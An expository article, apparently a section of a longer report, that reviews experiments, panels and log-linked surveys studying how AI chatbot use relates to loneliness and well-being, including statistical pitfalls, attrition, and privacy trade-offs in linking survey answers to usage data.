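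| | AI assistants, 2026 | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 625 | About 1,640 | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Time off | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Control group's time off | 1 day | No paid break | 1 week | 1 week |
| Change in loneliness | −0.10 | −0.03 (not significant) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Improvement in mood or well-being | Not significant | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

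(The effects are in standard deviations.)

Quitting Facebook in 2018 made people a little happier without clearly making them less lonely, while quitting AI made people less lonely without clearly making them happier. The two loneliness estimates are imprecise and differ by only 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. This is too little evidence to conclude that people lose real contact with friends when they give up Facebook but have no such loss when they give up help with spreadsheets.

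The 2018 participants reported spending more time with friends and family, by 0.16 standard deviations, but Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues found no significant increase in the number of friends participants met in person. Participants also spent some of the freed time alone, watching more television (0.17 standard deviations) and doing more things away from screens (0.25).

In 2020, the researchers had usable phone-tracking data for more than a quarter of the Facebook participants and about a quarter of the Instagram ones. People who quit Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app but only nine fewer minutes on all apps combined, so about three quarters of the freed time went to other apps. People who quit Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and moved essentially all of that time to other apps. Participants' own reports in 2018 had suggested a larger shift to offline activities.

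This matters for the AI study because its evidence on socializing is also self-reported. Participants may have spent some of their usual ChatGPT time on search engines and YouTube instead. Phone tracking in a future trial could measure how much time people spent offline, but not whether they spent it with anyone.

In the Facebook experiments, as in the AI follow-up, self-reports differed from records. In a December 2018 survey, weeks after the break ended, people who had quit Facebook reported using its mobile app for 12 fewer minutes a day than the control group. Among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's records, the difference was about four minutes and not statistically significant. The iPhone group was smaller and used Facebook less to begin with, so this is only weak evidence that people exaggerate how much a break has changed them.

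In seven earlier trials, giving up social media for at least a week improved well-being by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. The largest improvement, 0.47, came from a trial with only 140 people. The 2020 trials were about 20 times the size of any of the seven and found effects smaller than that average. Larger trials may also find smaller effects for AI, and a much larger version of the study by Zhao and colleagues would quite likely find an effect below 0.10.

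Even the 2020 trials are hard to generalize from, since fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed them. But random assignment was still useful. When Allcott and colleagues analyzed their data as if there had been no experiment, comparing different users and following the same users over time both gave biased results, sometimes with the wrong sign.

### Giving up a habit or never forming it

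A deactivation experiment shows what happens when people stop using AI assistants for a while. This differs from what their lives would have been like if they had never started, so the experiment could overstate or understate the effect of AI.

A short break may free up time that a permanent one would not. If someone puts off a report for two weeks because ChatGPT will soon be back, they can spend the evening with friends, but they still have to write the report. One participant in the study by Oh and colleagues described such a backlog after the four days. Because a break is a novelty, people may also try harder to see friends than they would if it lasted a year.

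On the other hand, two weeks may be too short to undo the effects of years of AI use. Participants in the Korean study were used to asking AI and felt they would burden other people by asking them instead. One feared looking like a "finger princess" (or prince), Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up. Some did eventually ask people, and two found them more helpful than AI. Another participant thought that people would have discussed things with each other more if the study had lasted a year. Ten people's impressions are limited evidence, but they suggest that people who have stopped asking others for help don't start again as soon as they lose access to AI.

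Researchers can also study the effects of AI by adding it to people's lives. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random selection of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Those who talked to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group also spent less time with friends and family in person. Participants in the AI group still rated the conversations as pleasant.

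Loneliness fell when researchers took AI away and rose when they added it, and that agreement is encouraging. But the two results could have different causes, because the French trial assigned personal conversations, which were rare among the Americans. Fréget told Fortune that talking to AI may sometimes prolong brooding and make a person less inclined to go out, but that wouldn't explain why giving up help with recipes makes people less lonely. The French control group also had no daily task, and writing about one's problems every day might make some people feel worse even without AI. In the trial with Canadian students, texting a chatbot was no worse for loneliness than keeping a journal.

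All of these experiments changed the habits of scattered individuals while the people around them carried on as before. If Ruth gives up AI and asks a colleague for help, the colleague may just tell her to ask ChatGPT. If everyone at the practice gave it up, they would have to ask each other, and the effect on Ruth could be much larger. An older study of Facebook gives some idea of this group effect, because Facebook reached American colleges one at a time in 2004 and 2005, with each whole campus getting it together. Allcott and colleagues report that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 40% more than the improvement from quitting Facebook in 2020. The comparison is rough, since the students were younger than the 2020 participants and Facebook did not yet have a news feed.

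## Panels that follow chatbot users over months

Giving up AI for two weeks made people slightly less lonely, but many of the harms that worry researchers would take months to develop. In a panel, researchers survey the same people at set intervals, often for a year or more, so they can tell whether people were already lonely when they began confiding in a chatbot or became lonely later. They also follow people instead of accounts. Ruth's log ended when she gave up her first chatbot, but if she had joined a panel, researchers could still contact her four months later and ask whether she had cut down or stopped.

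### Loneliness and social use over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months. According to PsyPost, the panel had four rounds of surveys, four months apart, and 2,149 people answered at least one. Half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia.

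In each survey, people reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, such as advice on life decisions, regular social conversations or companionship. They also answered one question about how emotionally isolated they had felt over the same period and completed a broader measure of their sense of social connection. In each wave, 26% to 30% of people reported some social use.

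People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next. People whose social use had increased also tended to feel more isolated four months later. With the broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to social connection being closer to a stable self-image, which a chatbot is unlikely to reshape. She would expect any changes to be "relatively subtle". That is plausible, but the researchers tried two measures of loneliness and found signs of harm with only one. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger, because it appeared with both measures.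 Randomized trials that took AI away or added it make it more believable that chatbots also increase loneliness than this panel could alone.

Together, the two links suggest a vicious circle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become lonelier. If this circle were strong and common, average social use should have risen over the year, but it did not change significantly. A few people could still be in such a circle while others reduced their social use.

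### How a cross-lagged model works

Researchers who want to know which of two things came first often use a cross-lagged panel model. It predicts each measure from both measures in the previous survey:

Loneliness now = *a* × loneliness last time + *b* × chatbot use last time + error

Chatbot use now = *c* × chatbot use last time + *d* × loneliness last time + error

The numbers *a* and *c* show how much each measure carries over from one survey to the next. The interesting ones are *b* and *d*. If *b* is positive, among people who were equally lonely in the previous survey, those who used chatbots more are lonelier now. If *d* is positive, among people who used chatbots equally in the previous survey, the lonelier ones use them more now.

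The simple version of this method can find effects where there are none, even though it seems to solve the problem of reverse causation. Suppose Maria is shy, usually lonely and a heavy chatbot user, and her chatbot use has no effect on her loneliness. The first survey happens to reach her in a good week, so she reports being only a little lonely. By the next survey she is as lonely as usual. The model compares her with other people who first reported being a little lonely, most of whom are usually that way. Her loneliness rose more than theirs, so the model attributes the difference to her chatbot use.

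The error can be large. Suppose shyness accounts for half of the variation in both loneliness and chatbot use, and the other half is passing ups and downs that have nothing to do with each other. Every correlation between the measures, within a survey or across two surveys, is then 0.5, and the model's estimate of *b* is:

(0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33

The estimate of *d* is also 0.33. The analyst would report that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, although neither affects the other.

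This happens with real data too. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* applied the simple cross-lagged model to randomly chosen pairs of moderately correlated variables from a large panel. The model produced significant "effects" in 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in published research.

*A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker and colleagues, 2015) proposed the random-intercept version, which the seven-game study of video game players used. Its two equations use deviations from each person's usual level. Maria's good week is then treated as a deviation from her usual level, and her return to that level needs no explanation.

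The choice of statistical model can change the conclusion. In *Beyond access*, a 2026 study of older Chinese adults, those who habitually used technology in fewer ways tended to have more symptoms of depression (a fairly strong absolute correlation of 0.56). But deviations from a person's own usual level of use did not predict their later symptoms (−0.01, with a plausible range from −0.11 to 0.10).

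Methodologists still disagree about when to use each version. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, rejects the simple one for nearly all purposes, while *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* objects to using the newer one everywhere. The newer version can't detect harm that happened before the panel began. If a man lost touch with his friends in his first year with a chatbot and joined a panel in his third, the model treats his loneliness as part of his usual level and excludes it from the estimated effect of chatbot use.

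The random-intercept model also needs at least three waves, because two answers are too few to separate a person's usual level from a temporary change. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* warns that in a small sample, the estimates can be unstable with fewer than four waves. Folk and Dunn's panel had four, but the longest panel of companion users so far has only two.

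### A single survey of Character.AI users

That panel grew out of earlier research on Character.AI. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages, for an extra $20.

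Companionship seemed more or less common depending on how the researchers measured it. While 11.8% of participants chose it as their main reason for using chatbots, 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with one. Among the donors, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

By all three measures, people who used chatbots more for companionship had lower well-being. Those who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored 0.48 lower than other users (plausible range 0.25 to 0.70), apparently on a seven-point scale. The gap was wider among people who used chatbots more intensively or were more willing to share personal matters with them. Neither pattern was clear when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their relationships.

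More intensive use of Character.AI in general went with higher well-being. But the researchers measured intensity partly by asking people whether they were proud to use chatbots, and contented people may be more likely to say yes. The link disappeared in the analysis based on chat histories.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Isolation may lead people to AI companions, or using AI companions may lead people to lose friends. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. Stanford HAI is less careful in *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). It quotes one of the researchers, Diyi Yang, as saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but a survey that asked people once can't show that anyone became lonelier.

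### Character.AI users a year later

*Living with AI Companions*, by largely the same team, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. It measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using chatbots, so the company's logs could no longer show how they were doing. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them. In the main analysis, the researchers gave everyone who had stopped a score of zero for use. That score is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish someone who quit because they had made new friends from someone who quit because their chatbot upset them.

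The researchers propose that heavy users tend to remain heavy users, that they spend less time with other people, and that this lowers their well-being. The data fit each step, but the links are weak. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start also did so a year later (standardized effect 0.42). Those who used them more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14), after adjusting for well-being at the start.

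Only the first of these steps uses data on the same people from more than one survey. The survey asked about time spent with others only at follow-up, in the same questionnaire as current chatbot use and current well-being. The researchers had no earlier figure for comparison, so they couldn't show displacement. A man who has always spent his evenings alone would fit the pattern, as would a woman who fell out with her friends in month 11 and then turned to a chatbot.

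By the paper's own figures, in-person contact accounts for less than a third of the total link between intensity of chatbot use and well-being, although the abstract also says that less in-person contact "mainly explained" such links. The path through in-person contact is −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02, while the remaining direct link is −0.06. The direct link was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is zero. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the direct link was −0.11 and significant, and in-person contact accounted for about a sixth of the total.

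The researchers tried to account for the missing months by blending each person's two survey scores to simulate chatbot use at points between the surveys. Higher use was linked to lower well-being at every point, but the link was weaker when the blend gave more weight to the first survey. This could mean that recent use matters most, or that people who are currently unhappy use chatbots more. The blend can't distinguish between these explanations because it contains no information about what happened between the surveys.

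With two waves, researchers can make a simpler comparison between people whose use rose over the year and people whose use fell. This would remove stable differences such as Maria's shyness, but it wouldn't show whether use or well-being changed first.

### A three-week harm between two surveys

Even a panel with many waves can miss a harm that is shorter than the gap between waves. Suppose Leo rates his isolation as 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. In week 5 of a panel, he starts talking to an AI companion every night and stops answering his friends' messages. His rating would be 6 in weeks 6 to 8. Then a friend visits, Leo deletes the app, and by week 9 his rating would be back to 2. If the panel doesn't survey him between weeks 6 and 8, it misses the increase.

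| Survey schedule | Leo's answers about isolation | What the researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 0 and 17, asking about now | 2, 2 | Nothing happened |
| Weeks 0 and 17, asking about the past four months | 2, then 2 or 3 | Perhaps a slight rise |
| Every four weeks, asking about now | 2, 2, 6, 2, 2 | He was isolated while using the app heavily |
| Every week, asking about now | 6 in weeks 6, 7 and 8 | Heavy use came first, then isolation |

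The second row resembles the questions that Folk and Dunn asked. If Leo averaged his 17 weeks perfectly, he would answer 2.7, but he may well answer based on how he has felt lately. He would also report his heavy use and his isolation in the same survey, so a cross-lagged model would have no earlier rise in use to predict his isolation from.

If many people had episodes like Leo's at random times, a survey every four months that asked about the present would catch about one in six of the episodes, and a yearly survey would catch about one in 17. People surveyed during an episode would report both heavy app use and isolation, so their answers wouldn't show which came first.

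A harm that passes in three weeks can still be serious because people can make lasting decisions in that time. Ruth resigned four days after her chatbot drafted the complaint. A survey four months later could show that she had changed jobs, but probably not that a chatbot was involved, unless someone asked.

Long gaps between surveys suit slow changes better. If someone calls their friends a little less each month, a weekly survey might show only noise, while two surveys a year apart could show a clear drop. A panel could cover both kinds of harm by surveying everyone every four months and a random subset every week.

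### Who comes back

Of the 1,182 people in the first wave of *Living with AI Companions*, 62.9% did not complete the second, mostly because the researchers could no longer contact them. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. Among the roughly 480 who remained, more than nine in ten took part again. Collecting a second means of contact at the start might therefore have retained more participants than a larger payment.

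Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense than average had about 37% lower odds of returning for the second wave, so the panel lost more of the people most important to follow. People with higher well-being were also less likely to return. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first wave to 4.41 in the second, and some of that drop must come from happier people leaving the panel.

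The researchers used a Heckman correction, which first estimates how likely each person was to return and then includes a term based on that estimate in the main analysis. It works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific may have been that variable, since it strongly predicted returning. But people who do a lot of paid surveys may also spend more time at home alone. Returning participants who resembled the dropouts reported more time with other people in person, so the panel probably over-represents people with little company.

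Folk and Dunn's panel had better retention, but only 979 of its 2,149 participants (46%) completed all four surveys. Another 466 completed three.

### Changing chatbots and unmeasured causes

The first wave of the Character.AI panel ran from September 2024 to September 2025 and the second from August 2025 to May 2026, so participants started and finished with different versions of the app. The researchers had no access to the company's records of updates. If an update made the characters more affectionate halfway through, the panel's results would mix the effects of two different products. A statistical model can adjust for an update that affects everyone equally, but if an update mainly affected lonely users, its effect would look like an effect of loneliness.

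The study's questions also changed. The first survey made people choose one main reason for using chatbots, and the second had them rate several reasons separately. The link between companionship at follow-up and lower well-being was not statistically significant when the researchers used these ratings, but it was when they used people's own descriptions.

The random-intercept model adjusts for anything that is stable and has a constant influence, even if nobody measured it, as *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains. It doesn't adjust for things that come and go, like Priya's week off work in the video game example. If a spell of depression led someone to chat every night in April and to lose their friends by August, the chatbot use could look like the cause.

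Folk and Dunn covered some of these possibilities by asking about major events such as moving house, starting a relationship, breaking up or having a child. According to PsyPost, people who went through a breakup felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more, so breakups probably don't explain the results. Depression, illness or a gradual falling-out with friends might still explain them.

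Attrition also makes rare harms harder to study. If a problem affects one user in 1,000, a panel has to finish with 10,000 people to include about ten who have it. At the Character.AI study's retention rate, it would have to start with about 27,000. Paying participants what that study paid, $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second, would cost about $208,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

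## Linking survey answers to usage logs

The researchers who ran the Character.AI panel could ask people about their lives but had no access to the company's records. An AI company can do both. Anthropic began interviewing its users on a large scale in December 2025. At first it kept the interviews separate from its usage logs, but by spring 2026 it was linking people's answers to their usage.

### Interviews by an AI

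Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that interviews people by text for 10 to 15 minutes. The team wanted to know what people did with Claude's answers after a conversation and how they felt about those answers. Researchers set the goals and approve the questions. Claude conducts the interviews, asks follow-up questions, and then helps the researchers analyze the transcripts.

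The first test was with 1,250 professionals from crowdwork websites: 1,000 from a general mix of occupations, 125 creatives and 125 scientists. In the general group, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, which would rarely show up in a log. One fact-checker described keeping quiet when a colleague said they hated AI.

The interviews also seemed to conflict with the logs. Anthropic distinguishes augmentation, in which a person works on a task together with AI, from automation, in which AI does the task for them. Of the professionals, 65% described AI's main role as augmentation and 35% as automation. In the logs, 47% of Claude conversations were classified as augmentation and 49% as automation, with the rest unclassified.

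Anthropic offers five possible explanations. The professionals may differ from Claude's users, or they may use other companies' AI for some tasks. They may rework Claude's answers after the chat ends, which would make a task look more automated in the log than it was. Their descriptions may not match what they do, or they may experience their use as more collaborative than it looks in a transcript. Under some of these explanations, no one has to be wrong. If a teacher has Claude write a lesson plan and then spends an hour changing it, she can fairly call that collaboration, but the log doesn't record the changes she made.

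The two figures may also be compatible, because one is a share of people and the other is a share of conversations. Suppose 100 people have the same number of conversations each. If 65 of them automate 35% of their conversations and the other 35 automate 75%, then 65% can truthfully say that AI mainly works alongside them, although 49% of all the conversations are automated. Anthropic would have needed the professionals' own logs to find out which explanation is right, but it compared their answers with logs from Claude users in general.

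Surveys and logs can also differ because they measure different things. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 sessions, 33.7% of which were data analysis. Scientists in a survey considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than data analysis. Perhaps they use Claude for the parts of their work that matter less to them.

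Anthropic also invited its users to be interviewed in December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic's report on the interviews, includes a good example of displacement. A South Korean user whose relationship with a friend had become strained talked to Claude instead of the friend, and said, "That's how I lost that friend." The log would have contained the conversations but not the end of the friendship, which the user could report only because they had noticed it.

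Claude classified the answers. Twelve percent of people discussed emotional dependence on AI as a harm, and 5% had seen it firsthand. For declining thinking skills, the figures were 17% and 8%. "Firsthand" included seeing the harm in someone else. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as average to have witnessed a decline in thinking skills, presumably in their students. Interviews can therefore reveal some harms to people other than the account holder.

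These percentages are not rates of harm, because the participants were active users who chose to take part, and Anthropic asked first about their hopes for AI and then about how its development might go against those hopes. Someone who had grown lonely might not have mentioned it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the same interviews and found that 42% of people gave no clear indication of how AI affected their productivity, so we can't conclude much from people not mentioning loneliness.

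### The Economic Index Survey

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) launched a monthly survey about AI and work, which also uses Anthropic Interviewer. Each month, the company invites a small random sample of people with personal accounts at least two weeks old, rotating the sample to hear from as many different people as possible. They see a banner in Claude, or get an email if they mainly use Claude on a phone.

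For the first results, Anthropic linked people's answers to their usage from mid-May to early June. It randomly sampled up to 20 sessions per person from its chat app, Claude Code (for programming) and Cowork (for longer tasks that Claude carries out largely by itself). It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, because so few sessions would give a noisy picture of their habits. This left about 9,700 people.

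Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work in a year. One in ten thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own job within the year, and more than a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60%.

Linking the data let Anthropic compare people's expectations with how they used Claude. Those who automated more of their sessions were more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, autonomy, contact with other people and sense of meaning at work. This may be because enthusiasts are more willing to hand over whole tasks. Anthropic can't rule this out, although adjusting for how long people had used Claude made little difference.

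In the survey, 68% of people also said they learned more with AI, and those who automated more were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because people were assessing themselves. A programmer who stops writing code by hand might learn a lot about supervising AI while getting worse at programming, and could honestly report learning more.

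Even 20 sessions give only a rough idea of someone's habits. If a person usually automates half of their sessions, the share in a random sample of 20 will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and in a sample of five by about 22. Anthropic reports that women's automation share was 7.3 points lower than men's, or 0.33 standard deviations, which implies that the typical spread between respondents is also about 22 points. Much of the difference between people with only five sessions could therefore be chance. This chance variation makes real links look weaker, so the lack of a link between automation and learning is less reassuring than it seems.

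### Who is missing

Ruth would not have been in the linked sample, because she quit her first chatbot after four sessions. She also wouldn't have seen a banner in an app she no longer opened. The two-week rule excludes people who quit Claude within days. Anyone who answered the survey in April but left before mid-May would have had no sessions to link.

The five-session minimum is reasonable for studying how people use Claude, but it could badly distort a study of harm. Suppose a chatbot's advice goes wrong for 200 of 10,000 users, and half of them cut back to fewer than five sessions. The sample would then include only 100 of them among 9,900 users, so the rate would appear to be about 1% instead of 2%.

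Surveying different people each month also makes it impossible to track how individuals change. If 20% of the people surveyed in May feel isolated and 20% of those surveyed in June do, the same people may have stayed isolated, or half of them may have recovered while others became isolated. The average could even improve because isolated people stopped using the product.

Rotating the sample still has advantages. It keeps people from tiring of the questions or changing their behavior because they have answered them repeatedly. A fresh sample each month also suits the survey's purpose, which is to track what users in general experience and expect at work. Anthropic's terms allow it to analyze a person's answers together if they take part in more than one study, but few people will be invited twice by chance if each month's sample is small.

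### The same users six months later

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published in December, examines how well-being relates to AI use. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to their usage.

How much people used the chat app was almost unrelated to how they rated their life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge or capabilities. People who said they used AI deliberately, rather than out of habit, rated all four higher, with correlations ranging from 0.17 for life satisfaction to 0.36 for self-knowledge.

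The comparison between intention and time is biased toward intention, so it doesn't show that intention matters and time doesn't. People rated both their intention and their well-being, and a cheerful person may rate both highly, as in the Nintendo study. Logged minutes don't have this bias. The questions also overlap, because people who feel they understand their own decisions will probably also say they use AI on purpose. Anthropic's logs cover only Claude, so a heavy user of a companion app could count as a light user.

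Life satisfaction barely changed over the six months, but people felt slightly less capable. *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the average capability score as 4.21 in March and 4.12 in September, with the largest fall on a question about building new skills and knowledge. Among people aged 18 to 24, the fall was 0.27 points, though the two reports differ on whether that was for the whole capability score or only that question. A quarter of this age group said AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over.

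People whose Claude use increased felt slightly more capable, according to 凤凰网. This counts against the simplest explanation, that using Claude more made them feel less able. But someone who used Claude for two hours a day in both March and September would show no change in use, even if their skills had faded over the summer. People who notice their skills slipping may also use Claude less, so falling use could accompany falling capability even if Claude had caused the decline.

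September is also when many young people start a course or a job, which can make people feel less capable. The study had no comparison group, and only 28% of the March participants answered again. Anthropic also wrote its own questions, although Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, told Al Jazeera that using established measures would have been fairly easy (Faisal).

The study still comes closer to measuring what Anthropic's logs leave out than the company's earlier research did. It also shows that a company can link usage to repeated surveys of the same people, which the outside researchers who have worked with Anthropic's data could not do.

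### Why outsiders couldn't follow anyone

Three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, used Anthropic's tool in its 2026 pilot program, but they received only categories and the share of conversations in each. The Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude. Anthropic reports that the group's early results suggest users are more positive when Claude is warm. But the group couldn't contact those users or look for their later conversations, so it couldn't find out whether the good mood lasted.

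Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes who might try to identify users and how. This threat model assumes a competent attacker with public information and the best available AI models. The released data should contain no combination of details unique to one person, nothing an attacker could match to that person's other records, and nothing that supports a specific conclusion about them. Anthropic argues that combining several studies wouldn't help an attacker much, because each has its own random sample and time window. The company says it would revisit this conclusion if it ran several studies on one sample or supported longitudinal research, which follows the same people over time.

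An invented example shows why following people is riskier. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users. One in 100 mentions working at a dental practice, one in 500 asks about resigning, and one in 200 describes a quarrel with a sister. These groups contain 100,000, 20,000 and 50,000 people. If the three facts are unrelated, only about one user fits all of them, and her sister would recognize her immediately.

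At Anthropic's request, privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people in the pilot data, with $1,000 of Claude credits. They identified no one, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users a group must contain. A higher minimum improves privacy but hides rare harms. If a problem appears in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 250,000 will contain about 25 cases, and a minimum above 25 would prevent them from appearing as a separate group.

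A company can follow users over time without keeping what they wrote. It could store each participant's survey answers next to weekly totals for 26 weeks, such as minutes of use and the number of chats after midnight. Each participant's totals would probably still be unique, so publishing them wouldn't be safe. But researchers could analyze them on the company's servers and release only averages.

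### Who could hold the linked data

One option is a panel of people who agree to share their usage logs and answer surveys for a year or more. A panel can keep surveying people after they quit a chatbot, cover several companies' products and remain independent of those companies. But recruiting people is expensive, and many don't want to share their records. Only about half of the participants in the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues shared theirs, even though they were already in a paid study about their AI use.

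Donated chat histories give researchers the full text of conversations, and people can choose which ones to share. They can also help check what companies publish. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyzes real AI conversations, says of the companies' usage reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate it" (quoted in Guo, *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*). But each donation covers conversations only up to the day of the export, so researchers miss later ones unless people keep sending new exports. Donated chats also contain information about people who never agreed to take part, such as Ruth's manager.

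Companies can also link the data themselves, as OpenAI did in 2025 and Anthropic has done since. This is probably the cheapest option, and the conversations never leave the company. But the company chooses the questions, decides what to publish and has a financial interest in the answers. People may be less frank with the company that runs their account, and those who quit in anger may ignore its emails. Outside researchers could write the questions and have a guaranteed right to publish. The three groups in Anthropic's pilot already have that right, even when the findings are inconvenient for Anthropic.

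The fourth option is an independent custodian, such as a university or a national statistics office, that would match usage totals from the companies with survey answers from the participants. The companies would never see the answers, and the names would be hidden from researchers. A custodian could also match Ruth's records from both of her chatbots, which neither company can do alone. However, rival companies would have to cooperate, someone would have to pay for the custodian, and one organization would hold sensitive data that hackers, police and divorce lawyers might want.

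A custodian seems the best option for harms that involve several products, but setting one up could take years. In the meantime, it would make sense for companies to link the data themselves, with outsiders writing the questions. The companies already have the data and have shown that they can link it.

### Recording more instead of asking

Companies could instead try to fill the gaps by recording more data. Anthropic now samples conversations every hour, whereas each earlier Economic Index report relied on a single week. The hourly samples show daily patterns, but they still cover only the times when people use Claude.

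Phones and wearable devices can record what happens in between. If Ruth had worn a fitness band, it would probably have shown that she lay awake until four on Wednesday night, and her phone's call history would have shown that she didn't ring Ines on Thursday. She wouldn't have had to remember or even notice either. Such records could also cover people who are too miserable to answer surveys, as long as they keep the device charged and wear it.

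But these devices don't measure feelings directly. A racing heart can come from fear, excitement or climbing stairs, and a quiet day at home can be lonely or restful. Software can estimate people's moods from such data, but it can't replace asking them, because its developers need people's own reports to train and test it.

The guesses would also need to be very accurate. If a wristband detected 80% of the bad evenings of the man who has 30 in 100, but also flagged 20% of his 70 good ones, it would flag 24 bad evenings and 14 good ones. More than a third of its alarms would be false, and he would seem to have 38 bad evenings instead of 30. Even a perfect detector wouldn't show whether a chatbot contributed to his bad evenings.

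An AI agent that ran all the time, with access to someone's email, calendar and microphone, could record much more. In Ruth's case, its records might include most of what her chat log lacks, such as the complaint she sent, her manager's cold reply and the quarrel with her sister.

The recordings would also amount to surveillance. Neither the sister nor the manager agreed to let a company record them. A company that knew when its users felt worst could use that knowledge to sell them things or keep them talking. An abusive partner or a court might also get hold of the recordings. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, 13.1% of people worried about surveillance and privacy, rising to 17% in Western Europe. One Dutch office worker feared a world in which "everything around me becomes smart in a way that slightly works against me".

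This objection is very strong against recording every user by default, though much weaker against a study in which 200 volunteers wear wristbands for a month and a university deletes the data afterwards. Default recording is especially hard to justify when a company could learn much of what it needs by asking users. If Ruth answered an email asking how the complaint had turned out, the company would learn more about its advice than from a month of her heart rate data.
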